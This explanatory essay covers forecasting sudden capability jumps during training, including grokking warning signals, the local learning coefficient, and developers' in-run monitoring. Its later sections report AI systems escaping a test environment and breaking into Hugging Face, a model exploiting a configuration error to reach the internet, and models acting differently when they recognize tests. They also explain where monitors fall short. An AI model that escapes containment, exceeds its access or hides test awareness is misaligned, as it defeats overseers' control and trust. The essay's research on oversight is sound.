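Missing a rise in ability can be more serious in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. During pretraining, the model only predicts text, so developers who find an unwelcome ability at step 10,000 can go back to the checkpoint from step 5,000. In reinforcement learning, the model may be running code or using other tools, so it can act on a new ability before the next test.

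### Warnings from inside the network

A signal inside the network might appear before any test score changes. Restricted and excluded loss provide such a signal for modular addition, and Howe's alarm provided one for induction, but neither method helps with an ability whose circuit nobody has described.

Several papers from 2026 look for more general signals. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) starts from the problem that the usual metrics don't show whether a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy is about to grok or will never generalize. In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, Xu had found that a network's path through parameter space ran mostly along one direction. In directions perpendicular to that path, the curvature of the loss grew by a factor of between 10 and 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalized.

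The newer paper applies the measure to other tasks, including SCAN, in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. These are still small artificial problems. The warning is also useful only if a checkpoint falls within the warning window, and tests every 5,000 steps would have only a 12 to 32 percent chance of landing in a window that short.

*ILDR* (2026) proposes another geometric detector for grokking. The detector relies on a network's internal representations continuing to reorganize and become more compact after training loss and training accuracy have stopped changing.

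*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) sets out requirements for a good warning signal. The signal should come before the transition, and interventions should show that it is a cause. It should predict the transition with a known accuracy, and the same threshold should work across tasks and random seeds. According to the paper, no earlier account of grokking provides a single quantity that meets all these requirements.

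A stable threshold seems the hardest of these to get. Even Howe's rule for induction raised false alarms in one artificial language, and developers who stopped an expensive run at every false alarm would probably soon start ignoring the alarms.

### The local learning coefficient

Measuring the local learning coefficient requires no knowledge of any circuit. The coefficient adapts the learning coefficient of singular learning theory to a single checkpoint, and it is lower when the parameters around that checkpoint can vary more without raising the loss.

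To estimate it, researchers start from the checkpoint's parameters θ* and let them wander in small random steps, with a pull back toward θ* and a preference for low loss. They record the average loss along the way and compute

λ̂ = (n / ln n) · (average loss nearby − loss at θ*)

where n is the number of examples. If the loss rises a lot when the parameters wander, many of them must have precise values, and the estimate is high.

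In the one-parameter examples with n = 10,000, the average rise is about 0.00046 for the loss θ² and 0.00023 for θ⁴. Multiplying by 10,000/ln 10,000 (about 1,086) gives the correct coefficients, ½ and ¼. A network that builds a new circuit usually comes to depend on more exact parameter settings, so the coefficient should rise.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the coefficient to divide training runs into stages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes the stages for a two-layer language model. The model first learns which word tends to follow which, then longer phrases. It then develops previous-token heads, followed by induction heads, and finally stabilizes. Howe used the same order for his forecasts.

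The coefficient can reveal changes that ordinary tests would miss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) examines transformers that predict numbers from examples in their context. In one run, the transformer first learned to answer roughly zero every time, then began to use its context, and the coefficient rose significantly. In two later stages, its behaviour on typical inputs hardly changed, but it got worse at very rare tasks involving large numbers. Plateaus in the estimated coefficient separated the stages.

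These studies estimate the coefficient at saved checkpoints to describe how a run developed. A forecast would also need a lead time and a false-alarm rate, which Howe measured for induction. Forecasting is harder because changes inside the network do not all affect the coefficient in the same way. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports that the coefficient rose rapidly during initial learning. The paper identifies later stages by a slope reversal, or by a peak or trough, in the measures it tracks, and it also discusses placing every boundary at a peak or trough instead. An alarm that responded only to a rising coefficient could miss some of these changes.

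The theory behind the coefficient also assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* acknowledges that an arbitrary checkpoint may not be at one. The two-layer linear network, for example, sits near a saddle point during its plateau. Parameters that wander from there can reach a lower loss, so the average loss nearby may be lower than the loss at the checkpoint. The estimate may then be negative, which a true learning coefficient never is. A negative estimate would show that the loss can still fall nearby, but it would not measure the complexity of what the network had learned, and it would come just when a warning would be most useful.

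### The dispute over forecasting

An early post listed on the Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page is titled *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*. Experiments like Howe's now offer the best support for that hope.

In a forum discussion of the learning coefficient, someone asked whether researchers could look at a network and see the algorithm it would later grok. The questioner suspected that the gradient partly points toward such algorithms from early on, but that the algorithms have little influence until they are nearly correct. If so, anyone who noticed the transition only when the algorithm began to work would have missed most of its construction. The questioner also worried that a method for seeing the algorithm earlier would help people build more capable systems.

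A researcher who works on the coefficient replied that performance on training and test data lags behind a transition. In their limited experience, the coefficient showed earlier that a transition was under way, for instance in very small networks that store more features than they have dimensions. They did not know whether it would show the first signs of a new structure. They guessed that the structure could be understood from information present at the transition, without reconstructing its growth step by step.

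In another exchange, a sceptic doubted that transitions matter much for the behaviours people worry about. The sceptic expected a network to learn those behaviours across a large share of its parameters, either without a transition or through a huge number of tiny ones that average out. The sceptic thought the stages found with the coefficient had a simpler explanation, which is that some abilities need several components and progress speeds up when the last one arrives.

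If the sceptic is right, an internal alarm would have nothing distinct to detect, but ordinary tests would catch the gradual change more easily. The evidence is mixed. Michaud and colleagues found gradual improvement on most tokens, which fits diffuse learning, but emergent misalignment fits less well because adding a single direction was enough to produce the misalignment.

They also disagreed about speed. The other side expected most transitions to take relatively few gradient steps. The sceptic tentatively suggested that every known transition takes up more than about 5 percent of the run on a logarithmic axis. In a run of a million steps, that means the step count at least doubles during the transition. If this held generally, developers could test each time the step count grew by a fixed percentage, such as 20 percent. That would put at least three tests inside every transition and take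 about 38 tests between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

But the rule has exceptions. The steep fall in BERT's loss took up only about 3 percent of the planned run on a logarithmic axis. Baherwani and colleagues also found jumps in Pythia models that began and ended between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Any of these jumps that began after about step 1,200 is also an exception.

### What developers do during a run

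The published safety policies of leading AI companies generally provide for testing during training as well as before and after deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adds that the policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it.

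OpenAI has published the most detail about how it monitors reinforcement learning. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and by keeping its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

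Studying smaller runs first is sensible, but results on Pythia models and emergent misalignment suggest that it may not reveal a change that occurs only in the larger run.

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review its reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

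An hour is short compared with the rises discussed here. If each training step took a minute, a rise of 2,200 steps would last about a day and a half. But this system checks for dangerous actions, so it may miss a new ability that the model has not yet used suspiciously.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a systematic argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in other safety-critical industries. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review each case and that any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

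The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes two further proposals. Developers would use mid-run checkpoints to attack their own test environments and find weaknesses. They would also track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set limits that block further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI calls them initial and expects to revise them.

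OpenAI reported that on 20 September 2026, a research model in training unexpectedly exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has also built a control that can halt model output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

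This incident is good evidence that developers can notice an unwanted action and intervene during a run. It is weaker evidence for the fourth claim of the steering argument, because the staff responded to something the model had already done. It also doesn't show that the model's abilities had risen abruptly. The model may have had the necessary skill long before it encountered a weakness it could exploit.

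Pauses in training do not always follow a warning. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident (*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

### What the measurements can miss

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the closest thing to a progress measure for alignment. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour across training steps, and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. The post doesn't give the interval between measurements, so outsiders can't apply the checkpoint arithmetic to it. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear.

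Tests also miss failures that nobody has thought of. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes giving some of its staff access to a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from those failures, and later restored limited access.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure followed warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the reverse. The test scores were still informative, because models that scored better also tended to do better in real use. But OpenAI expects more capable models to be better at recognizing artificial situations.

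A model that suddenly gained situational awareness, the missing skill in Krakovna and colleagues' main example, might also begin to respond differently to tests. Scores from before and after the jump would then not be comparable, when developers most needed to compare them. Tracking how often a model recognizes tests, as OpenAI proposes, is a sensible precaution, but it works only as long as the model reveals that it has recognized one. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that during training it also evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

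Overall measures of progress have a different weakness. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on capability based mainly on perplexity, InfoCom reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If L is the average loss per token, then

perplexity = e^L

so it is as smooth as the loss and can hide the same jumps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI proposes combining it with other evaluations.

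Outside researchers may soon be able to test whether internal signals like those in the grokking experiments give useful warning in a frontier model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four organizations access to internal resources that can include checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models while they are still training and plans to publish its findings.
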